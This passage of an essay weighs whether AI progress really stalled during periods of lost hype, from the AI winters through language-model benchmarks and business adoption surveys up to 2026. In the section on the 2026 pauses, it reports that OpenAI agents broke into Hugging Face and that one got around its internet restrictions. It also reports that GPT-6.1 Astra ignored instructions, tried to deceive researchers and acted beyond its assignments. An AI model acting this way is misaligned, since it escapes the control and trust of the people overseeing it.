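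At Nordhaus's rate for the period, computing power per dollar rose about 70-fold in those seven years. Even if each solver ran on a machine from its own year, better methods alone made the first problem nearly 30 times faster to solve and the second about 2,500 times faster. These gains came in the middle of a long slump in AI's reputation, on a kind of problem that had helped discourage researchers in the 1970s. Marques-Silva chose these examples in hindsight, so they are favourable. A 2008 solver still could not solve another problem on his list within its half-hour limit.

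Parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, also improved. Reported accuracy rose from between 60% and 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The error rate therefore fell by 24% to 37% a year over the first three years and by about 2% a year over the next sixteen. These rates are rough because the studies used different tests, but the fastest recorded improvement came just after the expert-system bust.

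Speech recognition was one of the few parts of DARPA's programme that went well in the late 1980s. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated programs on various transcription tasks. Its error rates are comparable only within a task, since a conversation is much harder to transcribe than a person reading aloud. Two studies of broadcast news found that the word error rate fell by a constant amount each time the quantity of training recordings grew by a given factor, so steady progress on this task required exponentially more data, regardless of investor sentiment. Extrapolating from such results, another researcher calculated that a program would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings to make no errors.

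Performance on other language tasks hardly improved. Grace quoted a researcher who said that programs that extract facts from text were still only about 60% accurate after at least 20 years of intensive study. Grace also warned that easily measured abilities may improve faster than others, and that people tend to report on problems where progress has been unusual. The surviving records probably make the winters look more productive than they were for AI as a whole.

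### Work that slowed when money left

Machine translation is the most plausible case of progress that slowed for lack of money, but the dates only partly support this. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown had no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964, all before the ALPAC report. Other projects continued after the report, including Wayne State University's until 1972 and Lehmann's at the University of Texas until 1975.

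Researchers also disagreed about what more money could have achieved. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's project, told ALPAC that fully automatic translation needed basic knowledge that nobody had, and that no one could predict when it would come. The director of Georgetown's project told *Science* that freely usable machine translation was four or five years away. His system had some satisfied users, including 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory who regularly read its unedited output. His forecast never had a fair test because so little money was available afterwards.

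The loss of funding very likely slowed translation research, since fewer people were doing it. How much it slowed the improvement of translations is unknown. Measuring this would require reading tests like those of 1965, repeated on similar texts in the 1970s, and ideally a comparison with a country that had kept funding the research.

Neural networks, which learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, are a less convincing case. The US Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's early versions, but the leaders of the main AI laboratories preferred programs that followed explicit rules, and ARPA funded those laboratories generously throughout the 1960s. Neural networks therefore lost their place in the field while AI as a whole still had plenty of money. By the 1970s, the major textbooks left them out. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, saying that no attempt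 to build learning programs from random networks had succeeded.

When funding for one approach ended, researchers sometimes moved to another. Peter Hart worked on a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute until ARPA cut its funding, which ended the project. He then moved to expert systems, the focus of the next boom. He built one for geology and later co-founded an expert-system company.

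### Technical limits or lost reputation

One reading of the winters is that inflated expectations signal real technical limits, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Raw machine translations were hard to read, Simon's prediction had not come true by its deadline, and expert systems cost too much to maintain. Even celebrated demonstrations were weaker than they looked. SHRDLU, a 1971 program that answered questions about toy blocks, impressed a generation of students, but its creator, Terry Winograd, later said that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable even with blocks.

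But expectations were high in other areas of computing too. According to Communications of the ACM, overoptimistic predictions from the same era about graphics, databases and scientific computing eventually came true and were surpassed. Someone who took hype as a sign of technical limits would have been wrong about databases, even though they would have been right about translation. The useful evidence about translation came from the reading tests, which an observer could have used without knowing how excited anyone was.

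On the other reading, reputation and capability moved separately. Programs for chess, satisfiability and parsing support this, since they improved while AI was out of favour. But these are narrow tasks, and the public had expected machines with general intelligence. We have no comparable record for general reasoning or conversation, so progress there may well have stalled.

Overall, the evidence favours the second reading for the rate of improvement on measured tasks. The first reading is right that programs fell far short of what people had promised, but programs can fall far short even while improving rapidly. A chess program that gained 50 rating points a year could disappoint everyone who had expected a world champion by 1970 and still beat the world champion in 1997.

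### Why repeated cycles are hard to forecast

In the standard hype cycle, the same technology falls and recovers, but each of AI's recoveries came from a different technology. People were enthusiastic about general reasoning and translation in the 1960s, expert systems in the 1980s, and neural networks in the 2010s. Expert systems never regained their popularity. This history fits Gartner's "phoenix" label better than the standard cycle.

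A forecaster in 1975 might have noticed the early expert systems at Stanford and correctly expected a revival. They would have had no reason to think that the revival would end after about 1987, or that a method missing from the textbooks would lead the next one.

A forecaster in 1990 would have had only one previous winter to go by. That winter is usually said to have lasted six years, which would have suggested a recovery in about 1993. Many accounts end the second winter around then. But in a large collection of English texts, references to artificial intelligence had fallen to less than a third of their peak by 2010 and were still declining, and Communications of the ACM describes the slump as lasting two decades. Even with hindsight, people disagree by more than fifteen years about when the trough ended.

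Anyone who judged progress by the reputation of "AI" would also have been watching the wrong field. Researchers who returned to neural networks in the 1980s called their work machine learning or pattern recognition, because AI had come to mean rule-based programs. In October 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 25% for other entrants. In an email that Grace reproduced, Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of network they used, called it "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited a large dataset and a very efficient program for graphics processors, which let the team train the network in about a week on one machine. The method had existed during the winter, and much of what it lacked was data and computing power.

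Performance records did not show the timing either. In 2013, a year after Hinton's win, Grace found that progress in percentage accuracy was slowing steeply in several kinds of machine learning, although it had recently sped up on some vision tasks. AI Impacts, a research group that republished the findings, added a note in 2017 that machine learning had generally progressed faster since 2013.

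## Language models: releases that were read as signs of stalling

Language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, are much better documented than the programs of the AI winters. Developers release new ones every few weeks, and independent groups test most of them. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, enthusiasm has faded several times, and commentators have publicly claimed that capability has stopped growing or slowed sharply ("stall claims"). One of the claimed slowdowns was real, but it lasted only about 15 months.

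### Two scales of capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(E − d)))

where s is the share of the available marks, E is the model's index, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates all of these together from models that have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks. If a is 0.2, a model 5 points below the difficulty level scores 27%, one 5 points above it scores 73%, and one 15 points above it scores 95%. By then the benchmark barely separates good models from better ones, and harder benchmarks have to take over.

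The scale is arbitrary, like that of chess ratings. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it.

The table uses the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. For each of four dates, it shows the best score of any public model on that date and a year later.

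| Date | Best model | Score | Best score a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 126.5 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 147.5 |
| 15 November 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 150.3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 162.5 |

### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no model since has led for a third as long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it by 0.3 points in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record to 130.0 that June, so the best score had risen only 3.8 points in 15 months, or about 3 points a year.

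The exact rate is uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is consistent with anything from no growth to 7 points a year. Measuring from GPT-4 also makes growth look slower, because GPT-4 was itself a big jump. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later scored only 113.0. In a longer series starting in December 2021, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points a year up to April 2024, though it warned that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

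It was reasonable at the time to suspect a limit. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that sometime after GPT-4, the AI companies themselves began to see diminishing returns from larger models. The commentator Gary Marcus had been predicting disappointment for years. In August 2024, The Economist reported that AI was losing hype.

While the best score rose slowly, the rest of the field was improving quickly. Anthropic's best model went from 119.5 in July 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or 11 points a year. Meta's rose from 109.7 to 129.0 in 17 months. A better explanation for much of the slow spell is that OpenAI had a long lead and released nothing much stronger while its competitors took a year to catch up. If general technical limits had been the main cause, the competitors should have slowed as they approached GPT-4's level, but Anthropic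 passed it without slowing.

Extending the rate of 3 points a year from June 2024 would have given a forecast of about 133 for August 2025, and using the longer average of 8 points a year would have given 139. GPT-5 scored 150. Expectations were falling as growth was speeding up, since The Economist's article appeared a month before OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, the first of a new kind of model.

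### Pretraining and the reports of November 2024

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that larger pretraining runs were improving leading AI companies' models less than the companies had hoped. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the developer adjusts a network to predict each next word or part of a word in an enormous amount of text. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved on their predecessors mainly because OpenAI used a bigger network and more text.

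Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2020 that the error in these predictions falls roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the error and C is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 0.89, an 11% reduction, and the next 11% costs ten times as much again. Pretraining had therefore always had diminishing returns. The news was that the gains were disappointing even to companies that knew this. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay written before GPT-5 came out, added that such laws describe how well a model predicts text and not how useful it is.

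The Information's report was about Orion, the model OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6, which was 11.4 points more than GPT-4 had scored two years earlier. That is steady progress of about 6 points a year, the same rate Epoch found for all the leading models of this older type. But GPT-4.5 looked poor beside o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier with a score of 142.7.

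OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason. In this method, the model writes out its working on a problem with a known answer, such as a mathematics question or a program that must pass certain tests, and software checks the result. The developer then adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce the kind of working that led to correct answers, and repeats the process over a very large number of problems.

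The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as its ordinary model V3, which makes the pair an unusually clean example of the effect. V3, released on 26 December 2024, scored 133.1, and R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is about as much as the older type of model gained in a year, and the intervals for the two scores do not overlap.

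Reasoning models can also use more computation when they answer, by writing longer working or making several attempts. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, that its attempts are independent, and that a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If the answers can't be checked, the user has no reliable way to choose among the ten, so extra attempts help much less. This second source of gains may have received too much credit, though. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists among the year's findings that scaling up computation at answer time "wasn't as big as believed".

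According to Epoch, reasoning models have raised the best score by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If o1's score of 142.7 had been a one-off jump, followed by a return to the old rate of 6 points a year, the best score would have reached about 153 by September 2026. It was actually 166 or 167, depending on the edition of the index.

It is less certain that reasoning training caused the whole acceleration. Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, when growth rose by 90%, and the change in METR's time horizon to October 2024, when growth rose by 40%. The first date is five months before any reasoning model came out. From April to October 2024, the highest ECI score among non-reasoning models rose from 127.6 to 134.3, a rate of 12 points a year. Something else must have contributed, perhaps better training data or better methods of refining models after pretraining. In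 an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared several possible curves and found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures.

The November reports were right that pretraining alone was giving disappointing gains, but they misled many readers because people had come to equate pretraining with progress. The best public score still rose by 13.7 points over the following year.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

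OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about a model that would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". More than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition to bring back the previous model, GPT-4o. Some commentators described the episode as a classic hype cycle.

Newport made the most careful case for a stall, first in a New Yorker essay and then on his own site. He asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". He based his argument on how models are trained, not on the public's mood. He compared pretraining to building a car and later training to tuning it up. In his account, companies turned to tuning after pretraining faltered, and tuning could improve a model on particular tasks but not deliver the leaps in general ability that their chief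 executives were promising.

Readers of his site disagreed about the evidence. One, a specialist in an obscure field whose employer allowed only older OpenAI models, found ChatGPT terrible at nearly everything the job required. Another reader told the specialist to try the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length. That version gave a confident wrong answer to a work puzzle and then cited invented references. A third reader argued that progress hardly mattered, because people would keep finding uses for AI as they had for electricity. This is the version of the recovery forecast that relies on adoption.

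On the ECI, GPT-5 was an ordinary release. It beat the previous record, held by OpenAI's o3-pro, by 2.5 points. The ten records set after GPT-4, including GPT-5's, raised the top score by 23.8 points, an average of 2.4 each. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at 150.1 on its release date.

Frequent releases therefore explain much of the disappointment. Had OpenAI and its competitors released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the public would have seen a 24-point jump at once, far more than the 13 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Instead, they saw a large gain with o1 and several smaller ones in the months before August. According to The Decoder, the lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A person who compares each new model with the last one will rarely be impressed, however fast the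 total is growing. The name GPT-5 was also misleading because it covered a family of models, the smallest of which, GPT-5 nano, scored 141.1.

Epoch estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, because it could then get more improvement for its money by giving a smaller model more reasoning training. OpenAI does not publish these figures. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 did not test larger pretraining runs either, and people had no basis for concluding from it that scaling had failed. *A Bear Case* had roughly foreseen this, predicting that OpenAI would put the GPT-5 label on a combination of its existing products instead of a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4.

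METR's record also shows a large gain. The first four horizons below come from METR's January 2026 table, and the last is a later figure.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 minutes |
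| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | About 12 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would put GPT-5's horizon at 171 minutes, still 49 times GPT-4's. If anything, the correction makes growth after GPT-5 look faster, because it lowers the starting point. Six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon 3.4 to 4.2 times as long.

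The ECI and the time horizon do not agree closely. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should have been twice as long as GPT-5's, but it was well over three times as long. Claude Opus 4.5 tied with GPT-5 on the index but had a 50% longer horizon. Both measures show rapid growth after August 2025, but they give different rates.

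METR's series also becomes hard to use from the spring of 2026. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Globaia, a site that summarises such records, gives the latest figure as roughly 17 hours. If later models also cluster around that value, the cause may be the limits of the tasks rather than a stall in capability.

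In the 13 months after GPT-5, the best ECI score rose from 150 to 166 or 167, which is 15 to 16 points a year. Newport was right in the narrow sense that no single release in that time brought the sort of leap he thought was over. But gains of one to three points added up to most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in less than half the time.

In early 2026, people again became bearish about AI and expected human-level systems to arrive later. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, set out to explain why. He has since called the result possibly the worst-timed thing he ever published, because the news changed as he was finishing the research. The index did not support this pessimism, as its best score rose from 155.1 to 161.7 between mid-December 2025 and late April 2026, a rate of 18 points a year.

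### The pauses of 2026 and the missing GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI-hosting site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, the company stopped all training of its most capable models.

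Expectations were very high when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which Franzen (2026) took as his title. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Less than four weeks after the briefing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

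OpenAI's cancelled flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, was by all accounts more capable than the model on sale, although the cancellation and a halt in training look like a stall from outside. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relayed the Journal's report that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assignments. A safety decision can keep the best available model from improving, but it is not evidence of whether a better one is technically possible.

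Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-6.1 was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". The ECI does not measure this, but a sceptic could fairly say that a model which ignores its instructions is not finished. The cancellation was therefore evidence of a problem with reliability, though not of a slowdown in the kind of problem-solving that benchmarks record.

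A pause of this length would barely show in the index anyway. The index rises 14 points a year, so even a two-month halt across the whole industry would leave the record only 2.3 points below trend. Epoch's 90% range for the next record in early September 2026 was almost 9 points wide, from 162.0 to 170.8. Lulls of this size also happen without any pause. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat it in July. By mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend line. Then GPT-6 Astra scored at least 166, slightly above the trend value of 165.3 for its release date. Epoch had fitted the line to models released up to June, so the fit did not include Astra's score.

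OpenAI resumed training after cutting its models off from the internet, and on 17 November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported the company's own results. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. On OpenAI's internal test of longer projects, it gained 6.2 points while writing 22% less text. OpenAI chose which results to present, but an outside evaluation, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), ranked the model above its rivals on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though it found the model bad at software engineering.

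Companies other than OpenAI kept advancing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was advancing. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress there, but admitted that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

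Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that it moved the ECI to a different statistical method on 4 November 2026, which will make scores from before and after that date harder to compare. If a newer model's score comes from after the change, its difference from GPT-6 Astra's original 166 or 167 may reflect the new method as well as the new model. A fair comparison needs both models' scores from the same edition of the index.

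GPT-6.2 Astra also shows that a release can disappoint people despite better scores. The blogger Zvi collected reactions in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found them mostly negative. Users said the model solved extremely hard problems but failed to understand what they had asked for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make its models nice to work with. Two and a half months after the "AGI era" began, someone who followed only the reception would have had another reason to think progress had stalled.

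### Whether the scales measure the right thing

Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say the scales are misleading than when they point to each disappointing launch. If benchmark scores rise much faster than the abilities people care about, those abilities could stall while the ECI stays on trend.

One version of this argument starts from the fact that reasoning training lets a model practise only where something can judge its attempts. *A Bear Case* predicted that the gains would not spread far beyond fields where answers are easy to verify, and that models would fail outside the settings they had trained in. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extended the argument to AI systems that do AI research. He argued that most skills take practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. Often the data does not exist, and simulations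 can't replace it, partly because the systems could not evaluate success at tasks they do not yet understand. He also noted that the companies have narrowed their efforts to coding and AI research, where these problems are minor.

The index's separate scores for particular fields give some support for this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The mathematics score means that Astra does as well in that field as one would expect of a model scoring 170 overall. Answers are easiest to check in mathematics. But programs are also fairly easy to test, and Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. So the differences between fields may depend as much on what each company works on as on how easily software can check the answers.

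A better test uses work that only people can judge. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and graphic design. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. When the index came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the increase comes from better software around the models, so the models alone did not improve sixfold. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the prediction that gains would stay in mathematics and code. The results are consistent with the weaker claim that models are much worse outside those fields, since the best of them still failed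 on about five projects out of six.

Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,500 professional tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix reported that every agent its designers at Berkeley tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. Models would score zero if they were nowhere near the standard, but also if they were improving quickly and had not yet completed a single task. The designers found that agents could already do a meaningful share of the easier tasks. Learning from experience may be a more specific weakness. Epoch built a benchmark around a board game to test it, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents the results as a sign that models struggle to improve as they play.

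Another objection is that developers tune their models to the tests. Epoch acknowledges that tuning can make the ECI overestimate some models, and it suspects that companies that publish their models' weights tune more aggressively. Epoch also uses scores reported by developers, who may report selectively, and it tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. These precautions address selective reporting better than tuning, because a model tuned to a test will score well no matter who runs the test.

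*General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of graphing capability, compares the ECI to IQ and argues that the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model, so equal differences in score need not mean equal differences in ability. It adds that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, which can affect trends such as the acceleration of 2024. If researchers respond to the arrival of reasoning models by writing many new tests of mathematics and coding, because those abilities are changing, any index built from those tests will speed up even if progress in other abilities does not.

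This is a serious problem for measuring how large the acceleration was, but less of one for judging whether progress stalled. Tuning or test selection could have hidden a stall since 2023 only if they also accounted for the Remote Labor Index results and the growth in METR's time horizons, which come from different tasks and scoring methods.

METR's measure has a weakness of its own, which is the 50% success rate. An employee who failed half the time would not last long. Suppose that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is h, it completes tasks of length t with probability

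p = 0.5^(t/h)

A model with h = 16 hours would then complete tasks of about 5 hours 80% of the time, and would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Real failures don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows how much a model that can sometimes do two days' work differs from one that people can leave to do that work unsupervised.

Requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens the time horizon but may not change how fast it grows. The formula keeps the horizons at the two success rates in a fixed ratio, so if one doubles, the other does too. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's horizon at 80% success was doubling every 4.2 months, close to other recent estimates of about 4 months for the 50% horizon. Much less is known about the horizon at 99% success, which is closer to the reliability many jobs require.

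The technologist Ramez Naam made the most direct case that reliability has stalled on the kind of work that is supposed to make AI improve itself. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on real tasks from its own research as flat. Flat results are evidence of a stall if OpenAI gave successive models the same tasks. But if its researchers hand over harder tasks as the models get better, the success rate can stay level while ability grows.

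Tests at Epoch are consistent with Naam's reading, at least for the level of performance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index. Epoch would need to repeat the tasks with next year's models to find out how quickly models are approaching that standard. Companies that pay for AI have faced a similar problem, because they often judge it by whether it does a whole job well enough to save them money.

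## Business disappointment with generative AI

By 2025 many companies had tried generative AI and seen little financial benefit. Their disappointment continued through 2026, even as the best models improved and worldwide spending on AI grew by almost half. Disappointment could still slow the growth of capabilities if it spread from customers to the people who pay for computing, because training larger models is expensive.

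### In the trough and at the peak

Gartner seems to have placed generative AI in the trough largely because of its clients' mood. One Gartner analyst said that the technology was past the peak and entering the trough, and that this matched conversations with clients around the world. The analyst described the trough as when companies work out whether a technology is useful.

In 2025, Gartner expected generative AI to leave the trough in 2026, when transformational uses would appear, according to TechRepublic. In January 2026, however, Gartner (2026) put AI in the trough "throughout 2026". CIO Dive quoted Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock as saying that expectations for AI "won't get lower than they are this year".

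Over the same months, Gartner raised its forecast for 2026 AI spending growth from 44% in January to 47% in May and 49.5% in September. TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* reports that in the September forecast, Gartner placed generative AI clearly in the trough and expected spending on generative AI models to grow by 117%.

In the January forecast, infrastructure such as servers and data centres made up 54% of total spending, and technology companies were building much of it for themselves, so most of the money did not come from disappointed customers. Some customers also paid for AI they had not chosen. Gartner (2025) noted in October that software companies had added generative AI features to products customers already owned, and that these features cost more.

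By contrast, Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak of the chart in August 2025, and Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* put agentic AI there again. Only 17% of organisations in its survey had deployed agents, but more than 60% expected to do so within two years. According to Gartner's Chinese edition of the chart, 42% planned to do so within 12 months and another 22% the year after. If they all keep to their plans, 59% of the organisations will have agents a year after the survey, so these expectations can soon be compared with actual adoption.

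Gartner's Japanese office also placed "frontier AI" at the peak in September 2026 (ITmedia, 2026). Today's frontier models are generative AI, and so are most agents. Largely the same technology was therefore at the peak as frontier AI and as agents, but in the trough as generative AI. Someone using the hype cycle to predict its future would expect a decline or a recovery depending on which name they looked up.

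### Surveys of business returns

The best-known evidence of disappointment is *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. It concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, on which companies had spent an estimated $30–40 billion. People often cite this as a 95% failure rate for AI projects.

The NANDA researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Sixty per cent of organisations had investigated a tool designed for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had succeeded with one.

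The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded. The researchers also reported that about 40% of organisations had successfully introduced general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. They described their figures as only directionally accurate because the figures came from interviews rather than company accounts.

NANDA attributed the failures to limits in the tools' capability. Most of the tools did not remember feedback or adapt to the way a company worked, so employees had to keep repeating instructions. This is a fair criticism of the products on sale in the first half of 2025, but the study covered only that period and could not show how fast the products were improving.

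McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of firms reported some effect of AI on their earnings before interest and tax, unchanged from a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40%.

Returns could have risen even though the share stayed at 37%, because a firm whose earnings gain grew from 1% to 5% would count once in each survey. But if better models quickly led to better returns, some of the other 63% would likely have noticed an effect in a year when capability scores rose rapidly. Either something other than the models held those firms back, or the models hadn't improved in the ways the firms needed, such as reliability.

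Companies' own management may explain part of the disappointment. Gartner (2026) reported in May that companies preferred small projects with incremental efficiency gains, which made it hard for their technology chiefs to prove that AI was worth the money. In another survey, Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or reorganised around it. About 11% of respondents did not know what their own department had spent on AI in 2025, and without that figure a department cannot calculate its return.

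### The Census adoption series

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. In August 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* reported that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from a high of 5.4% earlier that year. Roughly the same share planned to use it in the coming months. Shares in the Western companies leading AI development had fallen by 10% since the month before.

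The Census Bureau has since broadened its question about AI use from producing goods and services to any business function. A firm that uses a chatbot only for marketing might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so the two series need separate rows. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed the newer figures in August 2026.

| Question | First reading | Last reading | Change |
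|---|---|---|---|
| Old: AI used in producing goods or services | 5.1% in August 2024 | About 10% in late 2025 | Nearly doubled in about 15 months |
| New: AI used in any business function | About 18% in late 2025 | About 22% in July 2026 | Up 4 points in eight months |

Joining the old and new series would produce a jump of eight percentage points in late 2025, mostly because the wording changed. The two series also don't show whether adoption has sped up, since the new one is rising faster in percentage points per year but more slowly in proportion to its level.

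Within about a year, it was clear that the dip of 2024 was not the start of a decline. The Economist had not quite predicted one, but it wrote that there was no guarantee of success and that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. A fall of 0.3 points was weak evidence even for that, because a survey result can easily move by that much and then resume its trend.

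The later figures don't support the hype cycle either. In a standard cycle, adoption struggles during the trough and spreads afterwards. But on the old Census question, the share of companies using AI nearly doubled while Gartner moved generative AI from the peak into the trough, even as companies became less impressed with AI.

### The productivity J-curve

Wider use may not raise profits immediately, as Solow's paradox showed for computers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to retrain its staff, reorganise its data and redesign its procedures. Accountants and national statisticians mostly record the cost of these investments but not the assets they create. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing, and grows too fast once they start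 to benefit.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, it assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around AI. The new processes then make every worker 10% more productive.

| Year | Workers making units | Workers on the redesign | Measured output | Output including the redesign work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
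| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Measured output first falls by 10%, then rises by 22% between years 2 and 3, although the true gain is only 10%. By the end of year 4, the firm has recovered the 20 units it gave up. A survey in year 2 would record no return from AI, even if the model worked perfectly from the first day.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated this effect for earlier investments in the United States, including software and computer hardware. With the missing assets included, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official statistics. This makes the J-curve plausible for information technology in general, but the estimate covers only years before generative AI.

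The explanation's drawback is that it fits almost any disappointing result. If the redesign in the example had achieved nothing, measured output would still have been 100, 90 and 90 in the first three rows. Executives who see no return in year 2 cannot tell from their accounts whether they are at the bottom of a J-curve or have wasted 20 units.

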